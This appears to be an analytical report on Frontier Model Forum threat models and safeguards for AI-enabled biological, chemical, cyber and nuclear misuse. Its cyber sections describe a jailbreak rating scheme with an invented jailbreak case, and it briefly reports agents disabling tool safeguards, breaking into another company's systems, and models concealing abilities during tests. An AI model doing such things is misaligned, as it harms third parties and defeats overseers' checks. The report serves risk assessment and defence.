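Nemesys Insights designed its bacterial benchmark to address that question more directly. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue that scores on earlier benchmarks can understate risk. A model might score a reassuring 25% on a test, even though the questions it answered correctly add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task.

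The team attached each prompt to a specific task within an attack so evaluators can see where a model would help most. Some tasks, such as choosing a target or avoiding detection, have little to do with biology. The team also included requests a low-skilled attacker might make. They argue that low-skilled attackers are more likely than sophisticated ones to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model, and can still do a lot of harm.

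Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran all 1,010 prompts on an open-source model in the third paper of the series, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. They threw out a few nonsensical answers, including some in which the model had confused the bacterium Brucella with Brussels sprouts. Fifteen specialists then rated 942 responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety, and how likely an ordinary user would be to accept them.

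The team withheld the model's name because publicizing its performance might help attackers, an approach in line with the Forum's reporting tiers. The pilot shows that the method works, but results from one unnamed model are little evidence of how dangerous current models are. The benchmark covers only bacteria, and its reliance on specialists makes it slower to use than a multiple-choice test.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI systems that do biological research, includes an outside assessment. According to that assessment, the benchmark moves beyond information toward realistic threats but lacks an explicit scale for how serious an attempt at misuse has become.

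### What a laboratory trial adds

Neither benchmark shows whether a novice with a model can do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested that in a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave 77 of them access to the internet and to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

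Participants worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together modeled laboratory work with viruses. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests), so the trial was closer to a test of a model before safeguards are added than after.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few did, the trial was less sensitive than planned, and Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with anything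 from AI reducing success by about three-quarters to AI increasing it by a factor of 2.6.

Some of the other results favored AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The team pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been with more successes.

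The trial matches the Forum's threshold only in part.

| | Forum's threshold | Trial by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise | Individual novices working alone |
| Activity | Acquiring, making or using a biological threat | Separate laboratory tasks in an equipped laboratory |
| Comparison | Other available resources | The internet with AI tools blocked |
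| Amount of help | "Significant", with no number | About 1.4 times the success rate per task, with wide uncertainty |

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not quickly turn most novices into competent virologists. It also makes a very large average gain on these tasks unlikely. But it can't show that the models were below the threshold, because the Forum has never said whether a 1.4-fold improvement would be "significant." The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which are part of the Forum's threat model. The average volunteer's results may be a poor guide to what a determined group with money and a year to work could do.

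Other features of the trial could make AI look more useful than it would be to a real attacker, who would have to find a laboratory and complete a whole project. The researchers supplied a working laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked participants to combine them.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices might do better with more practice using models, or with better models. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

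The Forum helped fund the trial and had one representative on its advisory board, which authorized publication. The Forum's members had an interest in the outcome, but the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the funders had no authority over the design.

Controlled trials are the best evidence on novice uplift, but they are slow. This trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. A developer that waited for such a trial before every release would often be assessing a model it had already replaced. Benchmarks are quick enough to use before release but may overstate what novices can do. It makes sense for a developer concerned about catastrophe to add safeguards when benchmark results are worrying, and use trials to find out whether the safeguards were necessary.

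### Safeguards inside and outside the model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) lists safeguards against the misuse of AI to cause biological harm. Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model, train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, or control who has access. Developers can also help other organizations defend against biological threats, for example by sharing information with companies that make DNA to order.

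Only two of the techniques, training models to refuse and automatically monitoring their inputs and outputs, appear in every member's framework. The Forum labels several others as experimental, and it makes no claim about which combination works best. An outright refusal may prompt a malicious user to try less visible methods, so the Forum suggests that quiet monitoring could sometimes replace refusal.

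The Forum also argues that safeguards inside AI models will not be enough. Training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper over time, so another developer may eventually release an equally capable model without safeguards. Physical checkpoints would still work, because DNA suppliers that screen their orders can stop an attacker whichever model the attacker used. When the Forum wrote the brief, no law required this screening and some suppliers did not do it.

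A biological threat depends on what suppliers and laboratories allow as well as on the information a model provides. This supports the novice threshold's comparison with existing resources. It also means a developer can't calculate the danger of its model without making assumptions about defenses it doesn't control.

### Agents that use biological tools

The threshold and most of the safeguards concern a person who asks a model for help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) covers agents, which can plan a task, use other software and carry out a series of steps themselves. Biological tools are specialized AI systems, such as models trained on genetic data. Scientists use them to understand diseases and design treatments, but some of the same abilities could help an attacker.

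The Forum's first concern is that agents could lower the barrier to entry. Many biological tools are hard to use because a person has to choose the right one, prepare the data, run commands and interpret technical results. An agent could do much of this for someone who has never used such software. It wouldn't need to make any scientific discovery, only to make the tool's existing abilities accessible. Agents might also help people get around access restrictions or recover abilities that a tool's developer had removed.

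The other concern is that agents could raise the ceiling of harm. People who already have expertise might use them to coordinate several tools, search through far more designs than a research team could examine, and develop more dangerous threats than they could before. A test of what novices can do could miss this entirely, because a model might give beginners little help in the laboratory and still save an expert months of work.

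The brief widens what developers are supposed to look for within the biological weapons domain, which was already on the Forum's list. In May 2025 the Forum had full consensus only on novices. In July 2026 it told developers to account for experts, including states, and for agents that carry out harmful work with little human involvement. It calls this last case "loss of control," which it otherwise treats under advanced autonomous behavior.

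An agent and a biological tool might each look safe when a developer tests them separately but be dangerous together. The Forum therefore recommends testing them in combination, and monitoring an agent's use of tools and code as well as its conversations. Testing combinations is harder for developers than testing a model alone, because other organizations build most of the tools and can release new ones at any time.

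The Forum's evidence is stronger for easier access than for a higher ceiling of harm. On access, it cites a June 2026 assessment by RAND, a research organization, in which agents could already do some initial work choosing and operating biological tools. It also cites RAND experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into individual tools. On the higher ceiling of harm, the Forum mostly describes what agents "could" or "may" do. That is reasonable for a danger it wants developers to prepare for, but it is a weaker basis for a threshold, and the Forum does not set one.

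Some members had gone further than the Forum's shared account before the brief came out. By May 2025, OpenAI's framework had a threshold for models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or complete the full process without human intervention. The brief brought the shared account closer to what these members already tracked.

Researchers have begun to build the kind of test the Forum wants. *ABC-Bench*, a biosecurity benchmark published in June 2026, tests models as agents with access to tools. The paper recommends linking tasks to successive steps on a path to harm and comparing the results with those of clearly described groups of people. A benchmark like this could show whether an agent can complete the computer-based parts of a harmful project, but the physical work would need a separate test.

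### Chemical weapons

The Forum has no comparable account of chemical weapons. Its novice threshold, which describes what its members' thresholds had in common, covers only biological threats, although five of the six members had included chemical weapons. In the appendix to the May 2025 brief, the Forum quotes Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft on CBRN weapons, OpenAI on "biological or chemical threats", and Meta on chemical and biological work. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to a mass casualty event without naming a type of weapon.

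No other workstream has taken up chemistry, which a biology workstream could reasonably leave out. The Frontier Model Forum's list of publications up to October 2025 contains no issue brief on chemical weapons, and the Forum does not seem to have published one since. The AI Safety Fund's published grant descriptions mention biosafety and biosecurity but not chemical weapons.

The Forum has not explained this. One plausible reason is that chemical agents do not spread from person to person, so the worst chemical attack would probably kill far fewer people than the worst pandemic. Past chemical attacks by small groups have also killed relatively few people. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed over a dozen, even though the group behind it had money and trained chemists.

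That is a reason to work on biology first, but it does not exclude chemical weapons from the Forum's criteria. Iraq's 1988 chemical attack on Halabja killed thousands of people, more than the 1,000 deaths in the British definition of a catastrophic event that the Forum cites. The Forum also illustrates heightened marginal risk with a low-skilled group making chemical weapons.

Developers can't fill the gap by reusing the biology briefs. The same broad stages might apply, but the difficult steps, tests and safeguards would differ. DNA screening doesn't stop someone from buying the ingredients for a chemical weapon, and neither of the Safety Fund's two benchmarks covers chemistry.

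Outside researchers McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a single standard for how developers should report the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers following it would explain which threat model a test relates to and what result would cause concern. The Forum has not published a chemical threat model, even in outline, so a developer writing its first framework would have to work one out itself or borrow one from another company.

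## The cyber threat models

The Frontier Model Forum has published a threat-modeling guide for cyberattacks but not for chemical weapons. Its first cyber brief, *AI for Cyber Defense*, came out on 22 November 2024 and covered helping the people who protect computer systems. The threat-modeling guide, which covers attackers, did not follow until 13 February 2026.

The Forum named cyberattack as a severe risk in its advice on frameworks, two weeks before it published its advice for defenders. Defense was the easier place to start, because advice for defenders is less likely to help a criminal. But a developer drafting a cyber threshold in 2025 had only the Forum's general advice on frameworks to work from. In 2026, the Forum published more about attackers.

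The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers thresholds, tests and safeguards. The Forum says it based the report on discussions among experts from its member firms, though its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page describes close work with outside specialists. By the time the report came out, every member had published a framework that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

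### Which attacks count as extreme

The Forum does not say how much damage makes a cyberattack extreme. Its examples are destructive attacks on critical infrastructure and significant economic damage from data breaches. It also cites two precedents, NotPetya and the Morris Worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

These precedents are a loose guide. A common estimate puts NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion, which is at or just below the "tens of billions" in the Forum's general description of severe harm. The Morris Worm showed how quickly a program can spread through connected computers, but it did far less damage and would not meet the Forum's standard of severity.

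The Frontier Model Forum adds that many frameworks look for abilities that could "break the attacker-defender balance in favor of attackers". That would be a change in conditions rather than a single catastrophic event. If a model helped 20,000 novices each carry out one attack that did $1 million of damage, the total would be $20 billion, although no single attack would look like a catastrophe. The Forum leaves open how developers should treat this cumulative uplift compared with uplift that lets one attacker cause enormous damage.

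Members also disagree about what counts as a cyber risk. Meta's framework counts widespread economic damage from fraud and scams as a cyber outcome. The Forum's shared thresholds concern cyberattacks, and Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from the scope of its cyber classifiers.

### Attackers and their bottlenecks

The Forum borrows from cybersecurity methods to describe the stages of an attack. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain follows an attack from early research on the target to the final damage. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalog of techniques that real attackers have used, and Microsoft's STRIDE sorts threats by type. A developer can therefore start from records of how people break into systems, an advantage over biology, where there are few attacks to study.

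The Forum asks developers to find the steps where attackers get stuck and to test whether a model does much better than other available resources at these tasks:

- planning an attack, including collecting information about the target
- finding a "zero-day" exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about
- writing complex malware
- gaining wider access inside a system after breaking in
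- carrying out a whole attack on a well-protected target without help

As in its biology work, the Frontier Model Forum has not settled which combination of results shows that a model has crossed a threshold. The tests can also overstate a model's ability. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, an AI agent usually faces no defenders, so it might do worse against a company with a security team. In a capture-the-flag exercise, where the agent must break into a system to retrieve hidden data, it may succeed because the published solution was in its training data.

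The Forum found that members' thresholds were mostly variations on two ideas. One is "non-expert uplift", in which a model significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity skills carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is the "autonomous cyberattack", in which an AI system carries out an entire attack without human intervention. The Forum is concerned about the speed and scale of autonomous attacks, since an automated attacker can work continuously against many targets at once.

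The Forum doesn't define "significantly" here either. It suggests that members agree on a definition, and on what counts as "state of the art" security, since several thresholds depend on whether a model can defeat well-protected systems. Until they do, a company could decide that its model was below a threshold because the systems the model broke into were not protected well enough to count.

The Forum says that frameworks generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, such as state hacking units, though these groups may be able to do the greatest harm. It suggests that they may gain less from AI and may pay more attention to international norms. Some members are exceptions. Microsoft's highest threshold, for instance, includes a model that helps expert, well-funded attackers develop new strategies against hardened targets.

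Meserole's testimony to Congress on 4 June 2026 makes this gap harder to defend. He said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used advanced agents in operations, for tasks ranging from studying targets to stealing data. He also gave the example of low-skilled ransomware sellers, so his testimony provides evidence for both kinds of attacker. But he acknowledged in a footnote that nobody yet knows which attackers will benefit most, so a threat model built mainly around novices rests on an assumption.

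### Misuse and accidents

Some members' frameworks distinguish deliberate misuse, where a person uses a model to carry out an attack, from unintentional hazards that come from the model's cyber abilities. The Forum notes the difference but elaborates only on deliberate misuse. In its threat-modeling guidance, it advises companies to map how someone could deliberately misuse a model, and its safeguards are meant to stop misuse and fully automated attacks.

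The autonomous threshold is about how much human help an attack needs, not whether anyone intended it, so it is not a threshold for accidents. If a criminal gives an agent a target and leaves it to do the rest, the attack is both autonomous and deliberate misuse. In an accident, an agent looking for a faster way to finish an ordinary task might break into another company's server to get a password it needs.

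A developer needs different safeguards for these two cases. Refusing malicious requests and checking users' identities could stop the criminal. Neither would help with the ordinary task, because the user never asked for an attack. The developer would have to limit the agent's access to systems and monitor its actions.

The Morris Worm is a better precedent for accidents than for misuse, because the graduate student who released it did not intend it to spread so aggressively. The risk is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI found in July 2026 that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The February report mentions that models might conceal their abilities during tests, but only as a problem for future work.

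Meserole drew the same boundary in his testimony. He discussed attackers who use models and ways to limit the damage from a compromised agent, but not agents that start attacks themselves. He did broaden the Forum's threat model in one way, by arguing that "adversarial distillation" makes every cyber threat worse. Adversarial distillation is training a new model, without permission, on the outputs of a more powerful one, which can transfer its abilities but not its safeguards. If the developer of the new model releases it openly, criminals can use it without getting past any protections.

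### Abilities that help both sides

A security engineer and a criminal may ask a model to do the same thing, such as find a flaw in software. The engineer wants to fix the flaw and the criminal wants to exploit it. Blocking every such request would make attacks harder but would also leave more flaws unrepaired.

The Frontier Model Forum tells developers to weigh the benefits to defenders when they assess cyber risk, but offers no method for doing so. It is more specific about safeguards. A company can train a model to explain a security concept while refusing step-by-step instructions for an attack. Filters can take into account who is asking, what the target is, and whether the request concerns a step that usually stops attackers. Companies can also release a model to vetted security professionals before anyone else.

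The Forum acknowledges that vetting has drawbacks. People can fake credentials, and small organizations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements. Meserole told Congress that small, underfunded operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are especially exposed, because AI could make them worth attacking for the first time. The organizations that most need defensive AI might therefore be among the last to get it, unless larger security firms or public agencies use it on their behalf.

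Anthropic has published a much more detailed sorting of requests than the Forum has. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic separates cyber activities into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a company's defenses by attacking them | Block until the company can better limit access to trustworthy users |
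| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Repairing known flaws, analyzing security logs | Allow |

Anthropic divides finding flaws into two categories. It tries to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and it treats finding easier ones as low risk. This gives defenders a useful tool while giving attackers little they don't already have. But the boundary between the categories moves whenever another company releases a better model, so the limits on Fable depend partly on what Anthropic's competitors release.

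### Rating jailbreaks

The Forum's February report left out safeguards that protect models from compromise, such as jailbreak prevention. That autumn, the Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats. The announcement is undated, but Kumari reported the release on 9 November 2026, so the framework most likely came out in early November.

The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to be able to compare jailbreaks and fix the most dangerous ones first. An assessor scores each jailbreak in four categories. Each score runs from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

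Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a commercial model to look for flaws in the control software that water companies use. The model finds more real flaws than public tools do, but makes enough mistakes that someone has to check its work. The jailbreak works on several brands of control software but for no other kind of task. A moderately skilled user could run it, but the researcher needed weeks of expensive computing to find it. The researcher has told only the model's developer.

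| Category | What 0 means | What 3 means | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | About what the model could do with no safeguards | 2 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity without redesign | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated task with little effort | 2 |
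| Ease of discovery | Needs large sums, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 0 |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, which comes to 3 here. Ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood, which comes to 2. The total is 5 out of a possible 12, which the framework converts to a rating between low and critical. Tom's Hardware doesn't report the cutoffs, so this example has no official rating. The individual scores of 1 and 2 are also judgments, because the article describes only the ends of each scale.

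If someone posts the method online, ease of discovery rises from 0 to 3 and the total becomes 8. The developer now has a strong reason to act quickly, even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

If, a year later, anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws, the capability gain falls to 0. Tom's Hardware reports that this category is both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, and that a jailbreak offering nothing new has no significance in the grading system. The Forum stresses that a score of 0 does not mean harmless, and that companies should handle such cases through their usual policies and standard security ratings.

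This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, because repairing one company's safeguards achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it is a poor measure of total danger, because the ratings could fall across the industry while attackers became more capable. A marginal baseline for thresholds has the same problem. Comparing ratings from different years would require knowing what other tools were available in each year.

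It is also unclear whether two people would score the same jailbreak alike. The Forum plans to test this and whether the ratings match real differences in risk. Public comment runs until 21 December 2026, and the Forum will then prepare an updated version. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the system in the meantime.

Anthropic had published a very similar draft scale about four months earlier, which Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. It also has four categories, which correspond closely to the Forum's, and capability gain also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Getting a model to find the flaw before then would have rated highly, but the same result today would rate 0 because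 every scanner detects it.

The two scales are not identical. In Anthropic's version, assessors can raise the calculated rating if they think it understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic very likely helped write the Forum's framework, though Tom's Hardware had no confirmation of this. The Forum's announcement quotes an Anthropic executive thanking security experts "across member companies" for putting it together. Anthropic had developed its own draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its program for giving defenders access to advanced cyber abilities. The order of publication suggests that a member worked out the method first and the Forum then adapted it for competitors to share.

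### Testing in other languages

The Forum published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* on 7 July 2026. A model's knowledge may be more limited in languages other than English, or its safeguards may work less well. An attacker can choose whichever language works best, so a developer that tests only in English may misjudge how well its released model resists misuse.

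The brief adds no new type of cyber harm to those the Forum had already listed. It matters most for non-expert uplift, because someone who speaks little English and has little technical training may depend heavily on a model that works in their own language.

### Whether the guidance came in time

Meserole told Congress that the Forum had done its work "in anticipation of the AI capabilities we see today". To show that those capabilities were foreseeable, he cited researchers' prediction in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%.

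SWE-bench measures software repair, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks. Meserole's examples of real vulnerabilities are more relevant. An AI agent found and patched a flaw in the SQLite database during a US government competition in summer 2024. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 previously unknown flaws with AI in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that August.

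These examples support his claim that nobody should have been surprised, but they also weaken the Forum's claim to have been early. If the trend was visible from mid-2024, the Forum could have published its guidance on attackers well before February 2026. Its members had already acted by then. They had the February report's thresholds in place in January, and OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders more capable tools, eight days before the report came out.

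Parts of the report also became outdated quickly. The Forum listed nine cyber benchmarks that members had cited, including Cybench, which Amazon, Anthropic and Meta had used. By April, Mythos had completed every task in Cybench. Meserole said in June that many public cyber benchmarks were almost too easy to show further improvement. A developer could still use the Forum's list of bottlenecks, but would need harder tests to assess the newest models.

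OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, the most serious designation so far, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, more than six months after the Forum's guidance. Under OpenAI's threshold as it stood in January, a model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

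The Forum's shared thresholds would have been little help in deciding whether Astra had reached Critical. A model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets is already High under OpenAI's framework, and it would probably cross the Forum's autonomous threshold too. The Forum's consensus therefore describes roughly the level that OpenAI had passed before it reached Critical. For Critical itself, the Forum only quotes OpenAI's definition.

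The report's safeguards were more relevant. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools, which resembles the staged release the Forum had described. But OpenAI was already restricting access before February, so this is weak evidence that the Forum influenced the decision. The Forum's advice would have been more useful to a company outside its membership with no cyber program of its own.

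The jailbreak framework came later than members needed it. By July 2026 Anthropic had temporarily withdrawn Fable 5 after an incident and proposed its own rating scale, and by September OpenAI had a Critical model whose public release depended on its safeguards working. The Forum may have given members earlier drafts in private. But its public comment period closes almost four months after OpenAI named Astra a Critical model, so any company waiting for the revised version will have to rate its jailbreaks some other way in the meantime.

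## The nuclear threat model

In the cyber domain, the Forum could start from public records of real attacks. There are no such records for nuclear weapons, because no terrorist group is publicly known to have built one and governments classify much of what they know about how a group could. Because of this secrecy, the Forum's 2025 workshops with VCDNP, the Vienna research center, covered only the security of civilian materials and facilities.

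The Frontier Model Forum's workshops left out weapon design and considered only people who deliberately misuse AI. They also left out weaknesses in the AI systems that nuclear facilities use, so the research update does not cover a plant's AI failing or an attacker tampering with it.

VCDNP's paper on the workshops, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), draws on virtual meetings in July and October 2025 and on consultations with experts from both fields. Case Lackner and Kara left out high-activity radioactive materials, such as those used in medicine and industry, to keep the project manageable.

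| Danger | Treatment in the 2025 work |
|---|---|
| Designing a nuclear weapon | Set aside, because assessing it needs classified information |
| Stealing material usable in a weapon | Studied |
| Sabotaging a nuclear facility | Studied |
| Stealing other radioactive material | Left out of the Vienna paper |
| Weaknesses in AI that facilities use | Left out of both publications |

The Frontier Model Forum says its nuclear workstream also covers radiological threats, but so far it has published on only one of them, the release of radiation from a sabotaged facility.

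### Two outcomes and the barriers against them

The experts at the workshops named two outcomes as the most severe. One is the theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity that might be usable in a weapon. The Forum mainly means "Category I" material, which an international convention defines as at least 2 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233, or at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%, provided the material has not been irradiated in a reactor.

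The other is sabotage that releases a massive amount of radiation. Case Lackner and Kara cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident, whose effects are still significant almost 40 years later, as an example of what such a release can do. Either outcome would easily meet the Forum's criteria for severity and for harm that is fast or irreversible.

Nuclear sites already have strong protection, based on two principles. Defense in depth makes an attacker get past several independent barriers, so one failure does not let them in. A graded approach gives the most dangerous targets the strictest security, so a site holding weapons-usable material needs much stronger protection than one whose loss would do little harm.

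Operators try to prevent attacks partly by keeping layouts, transport schedules and security arrangements secret. If an attack happens anyway, they rely on detecting it and delaying the attackers until a response force arrives. Guards and fences work the same way whatever software an attacker has, but secrecy is more vulnerable to AI because a model might work out some of what an operator is trying to hide.

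### How AI might weaken the barriers

The Frontier Model Forum lists three ways AI could "theoretically" erode these protections. A model could combine scattered public information to find weaknesses in a facility, help attackers draw up and refine a plan, or produce convincing false messages or data to deceive staff or exploit insiders. Some companies track manipulation as a separate risk, but in this threat model it is a means of attack.

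All three depend on gathering and interpreting information, and the nuclear sector publishes a great deal of it. Regulators and the public want to know that plants are safe, so documents such as license applications and environmental assessments are often open to anyone. Publishing them used to carry less risk because people had to request documents and read them by hand. The Forum argues that the sector should now consider what someone could learn from all these documents together.

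Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and building skills, and carrying it out. Their experts generally agreed that AI would help most with the first two stages. At the highest-risk facilities, attackers would probably still need physical access to carry out an attack.

Both publications conclude that AI would mainly speed up known threats, and the Forum calls AI an "accelerant". A known threat can still become much more likely when weaker groups can attempt it. The Forum's biology threshold for novices is based on the same concern.

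It is unclear how much AI adds to nuclear risk. Some experts told Case Lackner and Kara that older software could also sift through large amounts of data, so the newest models may provide little additional help. The Forum calls its list preliminary and reports no experiments. Its account of nuclear risk is an organized set of expert opinions, with nothing comparable to the laboratory trial of novices in biology.

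### Access to material or knowledge

The Forum argues that the main obstacle for an attacker who wants a nuclear device is obtaining high-quality nuclear material, which is kept in guarded facilities. Breaking into them takes much the same abilities as attacking other critical infrastructure. The Forum therefore finds it hard to identify specifically nuclear knowledge that would be harmful on its own, and thinks this is easier in biology or chemistry. It suggests that it may make more sense to focus on testing and strengthening security at these sites "instead of frontier AI capabilities".

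Case Lackner and Kara, citing a 2006 article on terrorist bomb-making, say that a group might be able to build a crude device from public information. CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* reports that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources. A paper design is a long way from a working weapon, but if a student could produce one before the internet, a chatbot's help with a basic design adds less than it might seem to.

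The Phillips case also counts against the Forum. The US government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, so it evidently thought that some nuclear knowledge was dangerous even in the hands of someone without nuclear material. The Forum excluded such knowledge at the start of the workshops, so the workshops could not show that it was unimportant.

Even if obtaining material is the hardest step, a model's help with the other steps can matter. Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing enough material and, if it succeeds, a 1 in 10 chance of building a working device, for an overall chance of 1 in 10,000. If a model raised the second chance to 1 in 2, the overall chance would rise fivefold, to 1 in 2,000. Better site security could still do more, since it could cut the chance of theft by any factor, but that is a reason to have both site security and safeguards on models.

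The argument also fits terrorist groups better than governments. A terrorist group would have to steal its material, while a government might produce its own. Technical knowledge could be a more serious obstacle for a government, and guards at another country's facilities would not stop it from producing material.

### Who should do the work

The Forum leaves open whether AI companies or the nuclear industry are better placed to close the gaps. Companies could remove certain information from models or use classifiers to flag worrying requests. The nuclear industry could reduce the amount of sensitive information it puts online.

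Case Lackner and Kara go further, saying that both sides share responsibility but that it will fall "disproportionately on the international nuclear security community". Facilities differ widely and keep their arrangements secret, so no AI company could design safeguards against every way of attacking them. Safeguards are also easy to disable on open-weight models.

The recommendations for the nuclear sector include managing data more carefully, analyzing physical and digital security together, checking suppliers, and preparing staff for more convincing deception. Another recommendation is that AI developers and nuclear experts hold regular informal meetings, because few people understand both fields.

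The conclusion that another industry should do most of the work is convenient for AI companies. The paper's ties to the Forum also go beyond the funding of the workshops. Its author note describes Zaheed Kara as an AI safety researcher, but VCDNP listed him as the Forum's AI Safety Manager when it announced its 2 December panel. Neither publication can therefore be treated as independent confirmation of the other.

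The reasoning is still fairly sound. Site security, like DNA screening, works whichever model an attacker uses. But the point about open-weight models does not excuse companies that run closed services. They can still monitor their users, and a determined attacker forced to use a weaker model gets less help.

### Anthropic's work on the part the Forum set aside

Anthropic, a Forum member, had already begun to study weapons knowledge in its models. From April 2024, experts from the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tested whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information, but the findings stayed private. According to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed the tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret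 environment.

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, announced in August 2025, that labels conversations in real time.

NNSA and Anthropic could not simply exchange test data because of NNSA's secrecy requirements and the privacy of Anthropic's users. Anthropic instead generated artificial conversations from NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported more than 300 test prompts.

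In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful, since the only errors were the 5.2% of harmful ones it missed (0.73 × 5.2% ≈ 3.8%). Harmful conversations make up a far smaller share of real use, so the overall accuracy is a poor guide to performance in practice.

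The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the test had 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would flag none of those 80 nearly half the time. If 20 of 100,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, the same classifier would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag roughly 1,000 harmless ones.

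The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. This is a useful check, but Anthropic published no detection rate for real traffic, and people who disguise their purpose may be harder to catch than the fairly clear examples in the test.

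Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Forum so that other companies could build similar safeguards with NNSA. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the plan on 21 August, between the two virtual workshops. The Forum's research update links to Anthropic's account but mentions classifiers only briefly, as a way to "flag keywords". No other member seems to have announced a classifier based on NNSA's list.

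The project shows that secrecy was a smaller obstacle than the Forum's choice of scope implies, because a government agency can turn classified knowledge into guidance that a company without access to the secrets can use. But doing so took more than a year with a single agency, and it would be harder in workshops with experts from several countries.

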